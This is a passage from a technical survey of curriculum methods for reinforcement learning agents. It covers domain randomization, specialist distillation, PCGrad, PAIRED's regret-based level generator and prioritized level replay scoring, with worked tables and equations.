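Zhao and Hospedales (2020), in *Robust Domain Randomised Reinforcement Learning through Peer-to-Peer Distillation*, measured how the width of randomization affects an ordinary PPO agent. They varied wind, gravity, friction, body mass and starting position for simulated robots, and set the width with a number ε from 0 to 1. At ε = 1, for example, the walker's mass ranges from half to one and a half times its normal value. As ε increased, the agent's training return fell steadily. Its return in a held-out test setting rose at first, then dropped rapidly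 once ε passed about 0.5.

Their alternative trains two policies, each in its own randomly drawn setting. A penalty on the difference between their action probabilities makes each policy partly imitate the other. Each policy collects 2,048 steps per round and the single PPO agent collects 4,096, so the total experience is the same. Averaged over eight runs, the pair's test return held steady up to a much wider range of settings than PPO's. Each policy gets a new setting every round, so neither becomes a permanent specialist.

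*Distilled Domain Randomization* (Brosseit, Hahner and colleagues, 2021) used permanent specialists, training each teacher in one fixed simulation. A student then acted in all the teachers' simulations and was trained to match the teachers' action probabilities there. The methods were tested on three simulated robots, with 32 unseen settings for each. Uniform randomization worked on at most one robot, despite having as many training iterations as all the teachers combined, while every other method worked on at least two. The student matched or beat the other methods, but which method did best depended on whether the comparison used median or peak performance.

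Specialists can start as copies of an agent already trained on all the tasks. In *Improving Policy Optimization with Generalist-Specialist Learning*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2022) first train one agent on 1,024 Procgen levels until it stops improving. They then divide the 300 levels on which it does worst among 75 copies of the agent, four levels each. Finally, the original agent resumes training, using the copies' successful attempts as demonstrations. Starting the specialists before the plateau was less efficient, because a single agent learns the shared early skills faster.

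Jia and colleagues also show that a plateau can occur for reasons other than conflict. In their example, a corridor opens into five branches, and an input indicates which branch contains the goal. Early in training the agent only needs to move right, so it learns to ignore this input. It then keeps heading for the middle branch wherever the goal is, and needs many more attempts to discover that the input matters.

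Researchers still use specialists for difficult robot tasks. *Collision-Free Humanoid Traversal in Cluttered Indoor Scenes* (2026) trains specialists across 139 scenes cropped from a dataset of indoor rooms and 216 procedurally generated ones, then distills them into one policy. But a specialist assigned to an unsolvable level has no solution for that policy to learn, and specialists may behave differently in similar situations, which gives the policy inconsistent examples.

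### Is gradient surgery worth the cost?

The main evidence for PCGrad in reinforcement learning comes from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as reaching for a point or pressing a button. Yu and colleagues trained agents on groups of 10 and 50 tasks. With PCGrad, agents solved all of the 10 tasks and about 70% of the 50. Agents trained jointly without it solved fewer than half of the tasks in each group. Agents trained separately on each task eventually matched PCGrad, but needed about 2 million more samples for the 10 tasks and 15 million more for the 50.

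*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with a stronger baseline. This baseline simply summed the tasks' losses, but it used a larger store of past experience, a penalty on large policy weights, and rewards normalized as each batch was drawn. No specialized method significantly beat it on either group, although PCGrad's average was slightly higher on the 50 tasks. One run on the large group took about 15 hours with summed losses and more than a week with PCGrad. The paper attributes the original study's weak baseline to a lack of reward normalization.

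PCGrad may partly have had the same effect as normalization. Kurin and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to reweighting the tasks' losses at every step. In the two-parameter example, its step (0.2, 1.4) equals 3g₁ + 1.4g₂, so PCGrad more than doubles the relative weight of the task with the smaller gradient. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) adds that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step, and that its reliance on a random order of projections casts doubt on whether removing conflict is always right.

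Kurin and colleagues don't rule out settings where summing the losses is inadequate, and they didn't tune any method specifically for the 50 tasks. Still, their results remove much of the reason to use gradient surgery by default.

### Do larger networks reduce interference?

A larger network has more capacity to represent tasks separately. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) enlarged a simple agent until it had as many parameters as specialized multi-task designs, and it outperformed them. Enlarging the value network helped more than enlarging the policy network. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025) scales value networks to a billion parameters and finds that training on many tasks can then outperform training on one. Size alone was not enough, since simply extending a standard algorithm to many tasks reduced performance.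 Using a cross-entropy loss, as in classification, stabilized the value network's training.

Enlarging the network does not always help. When Liu and colleagues made the shared value network for BipedalWalker about five times larger, it stalled as before, while the versions that had information about the terrain kept their advantage. If two levels produce identical inputs, a network of any size must assign them the same value. Agents in multi-task research usually receive a code for the current task, which may be why a larger network helps more there than it did across terrains.

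Dividing the network can also reduce interference. *MoE-Loco* (2025) compared the gradients of five locomotion tasks for a robot that can walk on four legs or two. Gradients from two-legged and four-legged tasks conflicted much less in a policy made of several expert subnetworks than in an ordinary policy. *Keeping Jerk in Check* (2026) combines such a policy with a separate value network for each task, so that the tasks' differing returns don't interfere with one another.

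### How much of the trouble comes from conflict?

Researchers have traced little of the difficulty with broad level distributions to gradient conflict. The direct measurements by Yu and colleagues and in *MoE-Loco* compare tasks that differ far more than random mazes do, such as reaching versus pressing a button, or walking on two legs versus four. In language models, *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) measures much less interference between tasks under reinforcement learning than under supervised training on examples.

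Noise or a missing signal can also easily look like conflict. If two levels have unrelated gradients and we estimate each from a small batch, the inner product will be negative about half the time by chance. Researchers often report the cosine, which divides out the gradients' lengths, so a level that contributes almost nothing can appear to conflict strongly. Yu and colleagues examined training on two tasks and found that their conditions for harm held mostly before the agent began to earn reward on the second task. But one of those conditions compares the cosine with how similar the gradients' lengths are, and almost any negative cosine meets it when one gradient is much smaller than the other.

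Zhao and Hospedales, and Brosseit and colleagues, attribute the failure of wide domain randomization ranges to noisy gradients, though their comparisons don't separate noise from conflict between tasks. Distillation reduces both and also replaces sparse rewards with a teacher's example at every step. Liu and colleagues ran better-controlled experiments that changed only the value network. They found large performance losses from interference that can occur even when the tasks require the same actions.

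As the previous section described, random sampling matched the adaptive methods once Furelos-Blanco and colleagues made most tasks solvable. This is the strongest reason to doubt that conflict between updates is the main problem, because the agent still had to learn many different tasks with one policy, and ordinary summed updates were enough.

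## How does PAIRED aim for levels that are hard but solvable?

If the choice of levels matters more than how an agent combines their updates, the teacher needs a good rule for choosing them. In decision theory, a decision under ignorance is a choice made without knowing how likely each state of the world is. Dennis and colleagues treat the agent's possible policies as the options and the levels as the states of the world. They favor a rule called minimax regret and approximate it with Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED), which trains a second agent whose successes show which levels are solvable.

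### Three rules for choosing under ignorance

Jiang gives the example of an ice cream vendor who must order stock before knowing the weather. The table shows the profit in dollars from each order, followed by the order's average profit, minimum profit and largest regret.

| Order | Cold | Warm | Hot | Average | Minimum | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 250 | 200 | 150 | 200 | 150 | 600 |
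| Medium | 200 | 500 | 500 | 400 | 200 | 250 |
| Large | 100 | 300 | 750 | 383 | 100 | 200 |

Regret here is the profit the vendor misses by not placing the best order for the weather. On a hot day a small order earns $150 and a large one earns $750, so the small order has a regret of $600.

Laplace's principle of insufficient reason treats every kind of weather as equally likely and picks the order with the highest average, which is the medium one. Abraham Wald's maximin rule also picks the medium order, because it has the highest minimum. Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule picks the order whose largest regret is smallest, which is the large one, because it always earns within $200 of the best choice for the weather.

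Each rule implies a teacher. Domain randomization, as mentioned earlier, follows insufficient reason. The teacher for maximin is a minimax adversary, which looks for the level where the agent's return is lowest. The teacher for minimax regret looks for the level where the agent falls furthest short of what is possible. If U^θ(π) is the return of policy π on level θ, the two adaptive teachers choose

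$$\theta_{\text{minimax}} = \arg\min_\theta U^\theta(\pi) \qquad \theta_{\text{regret}} = \arg\max_\theta \Big[\max_{\pi'} U^\theta(\pi') - U^\theta(\pi)\Big]$$

In the maze, a minimax adversary can get the highest possible reward by walling off the goal. The agent then learns nothing, and the adversary has no incentive to change its levels.

A teacher can reproduce almost any sensible rule for ranking policies by choosing a distribution of levels for each policy. One policy totally dominates another if its worst payoff on any level is higher than the other's best. For a finite set of deterministic policies, Dennis and colleagues prove that a teacher can reproduce any ranking that never places a dominated policy above the one that dominates it and that treats policies with the same fixed payoff as equal.

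### Which rule picks a policy that succeeds?

Dennis and colleagues compare the rules on two small payoff tables, where a payoff of 75 to 100 counts as success and −1 to 0 counts as failure. In this table, level 2 is unsolvable.

| Policy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Average | Minimum | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 100 | −1 | 49.5 | −1 | 1 |

Maximin picks policy A, which never succeeds, because policy B loses one point on the impossible level. Averaging and minimax regret both pick B.

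The other table has five solvable levels. Policy A succeeds on all of them with a modest payoff. Policies B to F each earn the full payoff on four levels and fail one, which is different for each policy.

| Policy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average | Minimum | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 25 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 100 |
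| C | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 100 |
| D | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 100 |
| E | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 100 |
| F | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 100 |

Averaging now picks one of the policies that fail a level, while maximin and minimax regret pick A. Changing the probabilities of the levels doesn't help, because the payoffs of B to F average 80 on every level. Under any fixed distribution, at least one of them therefore has an expected payoff of at least 80 and beats A. In both tables, only minimax regret picks the policy that succeeds wherever success is possible.

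Dennis and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Suppose that every achievable payoff is either a success, between S_min and S_max, or a failure, between F_min and F_max. Suppose also that the gap between the two ranges is wider than either range:

$$S_{\max} - S_{\min} < S_{\min} - F_{\max} \qquad F_{\max} - F_{\min} < S_{\min} - F_{\max}$$

Finally, if some policy succeeds on every solvable level, then every minimax regret policy does too. Another policy can outscore the first policy only by succeeding with a higher reward on a solvable level, or by failing with a higher reward on an unsolvable one, so the first policy's regret is always smaller than the gap between success and failure rewards. A policy that fails on a solvable level has regret at least as large as that gap, so it can't be a minimax regret policy.

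The maze reward that Dennis and colleagues used doesn't meet these conditions. An agent that reaches the goal in M steps out of 250 earns 1 − 0.9M/250, and an agent that fails earns 0. Rewards for success therefore range from 0.1 to almost 1, so two successes can differ by much more than the 0.1 that separates the slowest success from a failure. For example, an agent that takes 230 steps in a maze solvable in 10 has a regret of 0.79, while an agent that fails in a maze whose shortest route takes 100 steps has a regret of only 0.64.

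The theorem also assumes that each policy has a definite outcome on each level, but reinforcement learning agents usually act with some randomness. In the five-level table, an agent that chooses among policies B to F at random before each attempt averages 80 on every level. It fails a fifth of its attempts, but its regret is 20, lower than policy A's 25. If we measure regret by average return, as UED methods do, minimax regret would pick this agent over policy A, which always succeeds.

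### How PAIRED estimates regret

Regret depends on the best possible return on a level, which the teacher usually doesn't know. PAIRED estimates it by training three neural networks at once. The generator builds levels. The protagonist is the student that the developer wants to train. The antagonist is a second student that the protagonist is compared against. For the maze, each round of training works as follows.

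1. The generator places the agent and then the goal, and then takes 50 turns placing walls. It sees the partly built maze, the number of the turn, and 50 random numbers that allow it to build a different maze each time.
2. Both students attempt the finished maze several times.
3. The program estimates the protagonist's regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return:

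$$\widehat{\text{Regret}} = \max_{\text{attempts}} U^\theta(\pi^A) - \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{attempts}} U^\theta(\pi^P)$$

4. A reinforcement learning update changes the generator and the antagonist to raise this number, and changes the protagonist to lower it.

The students can train on the maze reward instead of regret, while the generator still trains on regret. When Dennis and colleagues tried this, the students learned to solve more complex mazes, probably because each student's regret also varies with the other student's luck. The researchers still used students trained on regret for their tests on unseen mazes.

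If the generator walls off the goal, both students earn 0, so the estimated regret, which is the generator's score, is also 0. To get a positive score, it must build a maze that the antagonist solves at least once and on which the protagonist does worse on average. This relies on all failures giving the same return. On the unsolvable level in the two-level table, policy B has a regret of 1 because its failure gives a lower return than A's. An unsolvable level can also have positive regret with dense rewards, since one student may get closer to the goal than the other.

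The speed bonus also steers the generator toward the easier of two mazes that the protagonist fails. If the antagonist finishes one maze in 20 steps, it earns 0.93, and if it finishes another in 120 steps, it earns 0.57. The protagonist earns 0 in both, so the short maze gives the generator a higher score. Once the protagonist learns to solve short mazes, the generator no longer scores from them and has to build harder ones. PAIRED is supposed to produce a curriculum this way, without anyone defining difficulty.

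Taking the antagonist's best attempt, rather than its average, makes the estimate less noisy. It also changes what the generator gets credit for. Suppose a success pays 1 and a failure 0, and both students solve a level with the same probability p. The difference between their averages would be zero. If each makes n independent attempts, the expected value of the estimate is instead

$$1 - (1-p)^n - p$$

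For two attempts, this equals p(1 − p), the level's learnability. For four attempts, it peaks at a success rate of about 37%. The generator can therefore get a useful signal even from two equally good students, as long as they solve the level some but not all of the time.

But PAIRED can only identify a level as solvable if the antagonist sometimes solves it. PAIRED estimates regret as the difference between the students' expected returns. As Jiang points out, this estimate can't exceed the protagonist's true regret, because the antagonist can't do better than the best policy for the level. The estimate can be far lower, though. If neither student can solve a solvable maze, its estimated regret is zero, the same as for a maze with no route to the goal.

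### What the equilibrium theorems guarantee

Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist in PAIRED has a minimax regret policy if two conditions hold. The players must be at a Nash equilibrium, meaning that none can do better by changing its own strategy alone, and the generator and antagonist must together be playing the best possible combination against the protagonist. The generator and antagonist then count as a single player whose gain is exactly the protagonist's loss, so the result follows from the standard theorem for two-player games of this kind.

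Without that condition, they prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. The protagonist could always copy the antagonist, so its regret at equilibrium can't be positive. If any level gave a positive regret, the generator would switch to it. This guarantee is weak when the antagonist performs poorly, since two students that can't solve any hard maze satisfy it. Jiang describes another degenerate case, in which both students solve one level perfectly and the generator proposes only that level. He adds that random starting weights and noise in the generator seem to reduce this problem in practice.

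Neither theorem guarantees that training will reach an equilibrium. Dennis and colleagues note that learning with several agents may not converge, and Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) state in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that their related guarantees also apply only at equilibrium. All three networks keep changing during training, so an update that improves one network against the others' current behavior may no longer help once the others change.

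### The 2020 experiments

Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with domain randomization and a minimax adversary on the 15 × 15 maze grid. The minimax adversary used the same generator, but had no antagonist and was rewarded for lowering the student's return. They ran training five times for each method and tested each resulting agent ten times on each test maze. The test mazes included an empty grid, a grid with 50 random walls, and several hand-designed layouts.

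Agents from all three methods did well on the empty grid, but the minimax agents were clearly worse on the grid with 50 walls. The differences were larger on the hardest designed mazes. PAIRED agents solved Labyrinth in 40% of attempts and Maze in 18%. The minimax agents solved them in 10% and 0%, and the domain randomization agents never solved Labyrinth.

The mazes built during training suggest an explanation. PAIRED's generator began with few walls and short routes, then gradually lengthened the routes. Its students learned to solve mazes with longer routes than the other students could. The minimax generator was not rewarded for keeping a route open, and the longest routes its students solved stayed close in length to those solved under domain randomization.

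These results were good evidence in 2020 that choosing levels by regret can teach skills that random mazes rarely require. But they came from only five runs per method, and Dennis and colleagues chose the training settings using a validation set that contained a different labyrinth and maze. PAIRED also needed a lot of experience, as Jiang and colleagues report that the published results took 3 billion training steps.

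One failed variant of the generator moved through the grid cell by cell, choosing whether to place a wall, the agent, the goal or nothing in each. The students' average solved route was about 2 steps long, compared with about 15 when the generator chose where to put each object. Dennis and colleagues suspect that the untrained cell-by-cell generator built mostly impossible mazes, so neither student could learn anything. Every maze then scored zero, and the generator couldn't learn to build better ones. PAIRED's generator thus also needs a first reward to learn from, and it can learn to avoid unsolvable levels only if it starts out producing some solvable ones.

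Dennis and colleagues also tested a one-legged simulated robot called the hopper. The teacher applied extra torques to the robot's joints at every time step. The students first practiced without the teacher for 100 iterations. Over the next 300, the limit on these torques rose from 10% to 100% of the robot's own strength. Once the limit reached 100%, the minimax adversary drove the robot's reward to zero, where it stayed for the rest of training. PAIRED's teacher kept the task feasible, and its robot performed better with unfamiliar masses and friction.

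PAIRED estimates regret by comparing the returns of two students, so both must face the same task. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a PAIRED experiment in which the teacher could change a joint's resistance while the robot was moving, and training failed. The teacher appeared to distinguish the two students, and applied stronger forces to the protagonist while making the task easier for the antagonist. This widened the gap between their returns, but the gap did not show whether the protagonist's task was possible. The researchers did not fully establish how the teacher distinguished the students. The students may have begun to visit different states, so that the robot's state revealed which policy was controlling it. In another setup, both students received the same torques, and the teacher saw only the time step, not the robot's state.

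### Why PAIRED often falls short

The generator also has a hard learning problem, because it makes 52 placements before it receives a score, and one misplaced wall can make a promising maze impossible. If 30 parallel workers each build one maze per update, the generator gets 30 scores for 1,560 placements. It has to work out which placements mattered while both students' performance in the same maze keeps changing. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) identifies this sparse, delayed reward and the large number of possible levels as a central weakness of PAIRED. Jiang and colleagues add that the generator changes only through gradient updates, so it responds slowly to changes in the students.

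The generator also tends to settle on a narrow range of levels. We can measure this with the entropy of its choices,

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$$

which is about 5.1 if it chooses evenly among the 169 cells and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Mediratta and colleagues found that the entropy collapsed before training had finished. In an experiment that allowed up to 60 walls, the generator built sparser and sparser mazes, and the students did poorly on complex test mazes.

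The antagonist can be a poor standard in two ways. If it is better than the protagonist at something simple, the generator can keep getting reward from simple levels while the protagonist falls further behind, as happened in CarRacing. If the antagonist is no better than the protagonist, the generator gets no reward for levels that would teach either of them something new.

Mead and colleagues found signs of the latter problem in 2026. PAIRED did about as well as domain randomization in ordinary Minigrid mazes, but in the version with a key and a locked door, it did extremely poorly on test mazes that required the key. They argue this is because a maze scores highly only if the antagonist does well in it. As long as the antagonist can't use the key, a maze that requires it scores nothing, so the generator is unlikely to build one and neither student gets to practice using the key.

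Early attempts to fix this by strengthening the antagonist didn't help. Dennis and colleagues tried a flexible version in which whichever student did better on a level served as its antagonist, and another that compared the best agent in a population with the population's average. Both beat domain randomization and minimax training on the hard mazes but did worse than ordinary PAIRED. Dennis and colleagues suggest that the generator and antagonist could no longer coordinate because the antagonist kept changing, but the experiments don't isolate that cause. Training a population also takes more computation.

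### Entropy bonuses and imitation

Mediratta and colleagues tried to repair PAIRED in two main ways. To keep the levels varied, they gave the generator a bonus for high entropy, and gave the students a bonus too. To stop the protagonist from falling behind, they trained it partly to imitate the antagonist, a technique called behavioral cloning. The loss for the protagonist becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi^P}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^A(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi^P(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big]$$

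The added term is zero when both students choose their actions with the same probabilities, and grows as those probabilities diverge. In the two-way version, the antagonist also imitates the protagonist. The idea builds on the peer-to-peer distillation of Zhao and Hospedales, described in the previous section.

The agents trained on mazes with up to 25 walls and were tested on 12 unseen mazes. Each method was run five times, with 100 attempts per maze in each run. The table shows the average success rates.

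| Method | All 12 mazes | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 24% | 27% | 0% |
| PAIRED with one-way imitation | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIRED with two-way imitation | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIRED with entropy bonuses | 45% | 28% | 11% |
| Entropy bonuses and two-way imitation | 39% | 19% | 7% |
| Entropy bonuses and one-way imitation | 59% | 77% | 26% |
| Robust prioritized level replay | 64% | 66% | 40% |

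The entropy bonuses nearly doubled the average success rate. Imitation alone lowered the rate, probably because it made the students more alike while the generator was still producing a narrow range of levels. With both changes, PAIRED came close to a robust version of prioritized level replay, which selects from random mazes and has no learned generator. The difference between their success rates, 59% and 64%, is about the size of the variation between runs.

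Imitation was less reliable than the entropy bonuses. One-way imitation worked best in mazes with 25 walls, two-way imitation in CarRacing, and the entropy bonuses alone in mazes with up to 60 walls, so a developer would have to test the options in each new environment.

Some of the gain from the entropy bonuses may have come from correcting a poor default setting. In the 2020 experiments on unseen mazes, Dennis and colleagues found that PAIRED worked best with an entropy coefficient of 0.1 for the generator. Mediratta and colleagues improved on a baseline with a coefficient of zero, the default in a later code library. The two programs differ in other ways, so the coefficients may not be directly comparable, but the result is a reason to be cautious about comparisons that use PAIRED with default settings.

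Mediratta and colleagues also replaced the learned generator with random edits to existing levels, and used the two students' estimated regret to decide which levels to keep. In BipedalWalker, this variant did better than PAIRED but worse than ACCEL, which makes similar edits but scores levels using a single student's value errors. ACCEL also did better than the variant on three validation mazes. PAIRED's problems therefore can't all come from its generator, because comparing two students can also be a poor way to judge which levels are worth practicing.

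### A teacher that sees the student's scores

PAIRED's generator sees the maze it is building but gets no direct description of what the student can do. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026) introduces a method that gives the teacher this information, called Synthetically-enhanced Hierarchical Environment Design (SHED). SHED tests the student on a fixed set of 10 or 15 evaluation levels. The teacher receives the scores and chooses the parameters of the next training level. The student trains on that level for a set number of steps and then takes the tests again.

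SHED doesn't estimate regret. If the student's score on evaluation level i changes by ωᵢ, the teacher earns

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \omega_i - \eta\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{(\omega_i-\bar\omega)^2}{\bar\omega^2}}$$

where ω̄ is the average change and η sets the weight of the penalty for uneven progress. With two evaluation levels, gains of 0.1 and 0.1 have no penalty. A gain of 0.3 and a loss of 0.1 have the same total, but the square root is then 2.8. An unsolvable training level should usually earn the teacher little, since practicing on it seldom improves the scores elsewhere. One weakness of the formula is that the penalty can become enormous when the average change is close to zero, even if the individual changes are small.

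The teacher needs many examples of how training on a level changes a student, and each example requires a round of training. Li and colleagues reduce the number of rounds needed by using a diffusion model, a generative model that turns random noise into realistic data. Given a student's current scores and a proposed level, the model predicts the student's scores after training on that level. The teacher then learns from both real and predicted examples.

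Li and colleagues allowed each student only 50 training levels. They trained the teacher on 50 students in succession, or 2,500 levels, and reported how the last student performed. In a maze, a lunar landing simulator and BipedalWalker, SHED's students did better on unseen levels than students trained with PAIRED, ACCEL or domain randomization. PAIRED's results varied widely across the five runs. Without the diffusion model, SHED did about as well as ACCEL in the maze and the lunar lander, so the predicted examples account for much of its advantage there.

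The comparison applies to cases where new levels are scarce, which the other methods were not designed for. Each student received 1,000 PPO updates, whereas the original ACCEL experiments used 30,000. SHED's teacher also had an easier task in the maze than PAIRED's generator normally has, because it chose only a few general features, such as size and structure, and ChatGPT turned them into feasible mazes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that SHED may lose efficiency when the teacher has to set many parameters.

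SHED's argument that a small set of evaluation levels can represent a student's ability assumes that small changes to a level cause small changes in performance. That may be reasonable for wind strength in the lunar lander, but adding one wall can make a maze unsolvable. The theorems about minimax regret don't apply to SHED, because it aims for broad progress on its evaluation levels.

### Restricting the adversary to feasible levels

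A developer who cares about the worst case may prefer to keep the minimax adversary and penalize it for choosing impossible levels. Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, call a level feasible if some policy can earn an average return of at least λ on it. The developer sets λ, for example at the lowest return that a perfect agent should be able to get after deployment. The payoff that the adversary tries to minimize becomes

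$$U_\lambda(\pi,\theta) = \begin{cases} C & \text{if } \max_{\pi'} U^\theta(\pi') < \lambda \\ U^\theta(\pi) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

C is a large positive number, so an infeasible level costs the adversary more than it could gain by making the agent fail.

Lanier and colleagues imagine a robot that must decide whether to look for a bowl placed in one of three cabinets. The left one is easy to reach, the middle one is harder, and the right one is locked. The robot loses points for a failed search. An ordinary minimax adversary always puts the bowl in the locked cabinet, so the robot's best response is to never look. If the adversary is penalized 500 points for infeasible choices, it uses the middle cabinet, and the robot learns to always look.

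Another test of the idea used a grid world called Lava World, which has a small platform surrounded by lava. The agent can't see the goal and loses 1 point per step for up to 20 steps. Stepping into lava costs 15 points and ends the episode, even if the goal is there. The minimax adversary always put the goal in the lava, and the agent learned to jump in at once, because losing 15 points was better than losing 20 while searching for a goal it couldn't reach. The agent learned the same behavior under domain randomization, since most possible goal positions were in the lava.

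A regret-maximizing teacher did better, but still put some goals in the lava. These goals have positive regret because an agent that searches the platform for 20 steps scores 5 points lower than one that jumps into the lava immediately. Adding the feasibility penalty removed these goals, and the resulting agent had the best worst-case return on the goals it could safely reach.

In three simulated robot tasks, where the adversary controlled random forces on the robot's torso, the feasibility penalty again gave strong worst-case results across the values of λ that Lanier and colleagues tried. Minimax training failed consistently. Domain randomization and regret did well for some values of λ but left the robot vulnerable for others. All the game-based objectives used the same procedure for finding an approximate equilibrium, so the experiment mainly compares objectives and doesn't test PAIRED's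 own training method. It also favors the feasibility penalty, because it measured the lowest return on any feasible level, which the penalty was designed to improve.

The method takes a lot of compute because it trains a separate policy on each candidate level to estimate whether the level is feasible. A level can look impossible just because that policy failed to learn it, as with PAIRED's antagonist. Lanier and colleagues found candidate levels by random search, and the forces in the robot tasks had only two parameters. They leave open how to search efficiently when a level has many parameters.

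## How do prioritized level replay and ACCEL choose levels?

Much of PAIRED's trouble comes from having to train its generator to build good levels. A simpler approach is to generate levels at random and choose only which ones the agent should practice again. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2021) introduced the best-known method of this kind, called PLR. It works in any environment where each level has an identifier, such as a random seed, that can be used to load the level again. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes PLR as widely adopted and uses the same rule to pick levels.

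### How PLR picks the next level

Before each episode, PLR randomly either draws a new level or replays an old one. If the set of training levels is small, the chance of a replay equals the fraction of them the agent has already seen. In the maze, where new levels never run out, the chance is fixed, for example at 0.5. After the episode, PLR scores the level by estimating how much the agent could still learn from it, and records when the agent played it.

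When PLR replays, it picks level i with probability

$$P(i) = (1-\rho)\,P_S(i) + \rho\,P_C(i)$$

The first part favors levels with high scores, and the second favors levels that the agent hasn't played for a long time. The staleness weight ρ sets the balance. The two parts are

$$P_S(i) = \frac{\text{rank}(i)^{-1/\beta}}{\sum_j \text{rank}(j)^{-1/\beta}} \qquad P_C(i) = \frac{c - C_i}{\sum_j (c - C_j)}$$

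The level with the highest score has rank 1. The temperature β controls how strongly PLR favors the top ranks, c is the number of episodes so far, and Cᵢ is the episode in which the agent last played level i.

Suppose there are four levels, the temperature is 1 and the staleness weight is 0.1. The score-based shares are then in the ratio 1 : 1/2 : 1/3 : 1/4.

| Rank | Score-based share | Staleness share | Replay probability |
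|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.1 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.3 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.6 | 0.17 |

Staleness raises the last level's probability to match the third's. The agent has changed since it last played that level, so its score may be out of date, and PLR can update the score only by replaying the level.

Lower temperatures concentrate practice on very few levels. At a temperature of 0.1, which Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel used, the top-ranked level gets 99.9% of the score-based share however many levels there are. At 0.3, a later setting for mazes, it gets about 87%. At these temperatures, PLR mostly repeats the top-ranked level until its score falls and another level replaces it.

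If new levels never run out, PLR keeps a buffer of limited size, such as 4,000 levels. Once the buffer is full, a new level replaces the one with the lowest replay probability only if the new level has a higher score. A low-scoring level that the agent has just played is the most likely to be replaced, because the staleness term adds nothing to its replay probability.

### Three ways to score a level

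The original score is the average size of the value error over an attempt of T steps:

$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T} |\hat A_t|$$

Here Âₜ is the advantage from generalized advantage estimation, which is also the difference between the value network's prediction and its training target. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel expected this difference to be large on levels at the limit of the agent's ability, where results vary. On levels far too hard for the agent, the network soon learns to predict failure, so the difference should be small.

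Later in 2021, Jiang and colleagues proposed two scores that are meant to be closer to regret. They argued that the original score may train the value network quickly but can push the agent toward policies with highly variable results. Positive value loss (PVL) counts only the steps on which things went better than predicted. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) compares the prediction with R_max, the highest return that the agent has ever achieved on the level:

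$$\text{PVL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T} \max(\hat A_t, 0) \qquad \text{MaxMC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T} \big(R_{\max} - V(s_t)\big)$$

With dense rewards, they compute MaxMC from the first prediction alone, as R_max − V(s₀).

We can compare the scores in the earlier success-or-failure case, assuming the value estimate is accurate. On a level with success rate p, the error is 1 − p for a success and −p for a failure. The original score averages 2p(1 − p), and PVL averages p(1 − p), which is the level's learnability. MaxMC is 0 until the agent first succeeds and 1 − p from then on.

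| Level | Original score | PVL | MaxMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solvable, but never yet solved | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solved 10% of the time | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Solved 90% of the time | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Mastered | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MaxMC therefore gives its highest scores to levels that the agent has rarely solved, while the other two give theirs to levels that it solves about half the time. All three give the same score to an unsolvable level and to a solvable one that the agent has never solved. PAIRED has the same problem when neither student succeeds. MaxMC can also underestimate regret on levels that the agent does solve. If the agent always takes 80 steps in a maze that it could finish in 30, its best return is no higher than its usual one, so the score is about 0 although the regret is 0.2.

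The table shows averages, but PLR scores a level from a single attempt. On a level the agent solves half the time, PVL is 0.5 after a success and 0 after a failure, so one failure can send a useful level to the bottom of the ranking. The other two scores are 0.5 either way. *Avalon-M1* (2026) uses PLR's replay rule with a running average over visits, which reduces this noise only a little because the newest visit has a weight of 0.8. It has no value network, so it compares several attempts at the same task, and a group of attempts with equal rewards counts as 0.

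The scores are less reliable when the value network is wrong. In the earlier example, the mazes look alike at the start, half have no route, and the agent always solves the rest. If the network predicts 0.5 throughout, all three scores are 0.5 on the mastered mazes, so PLR keeps replaying levels the agent can no longer learn from. On the unsolvable mazes, the original score is also 0.5, PVL is 0 and MaxMC is −0.5. In a real episode, the prediction improves as the agent sees more of the maze, so the errors are smaller.

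Furelos-Blanco and colleagues found that MaxMC worked significantly better than PVL in their environment of rooms and locked doors, although PVL may have needed different settings. They also cite Rutherford and colleagues' finding that both scores follow the success rate rather than regret.

### The first results

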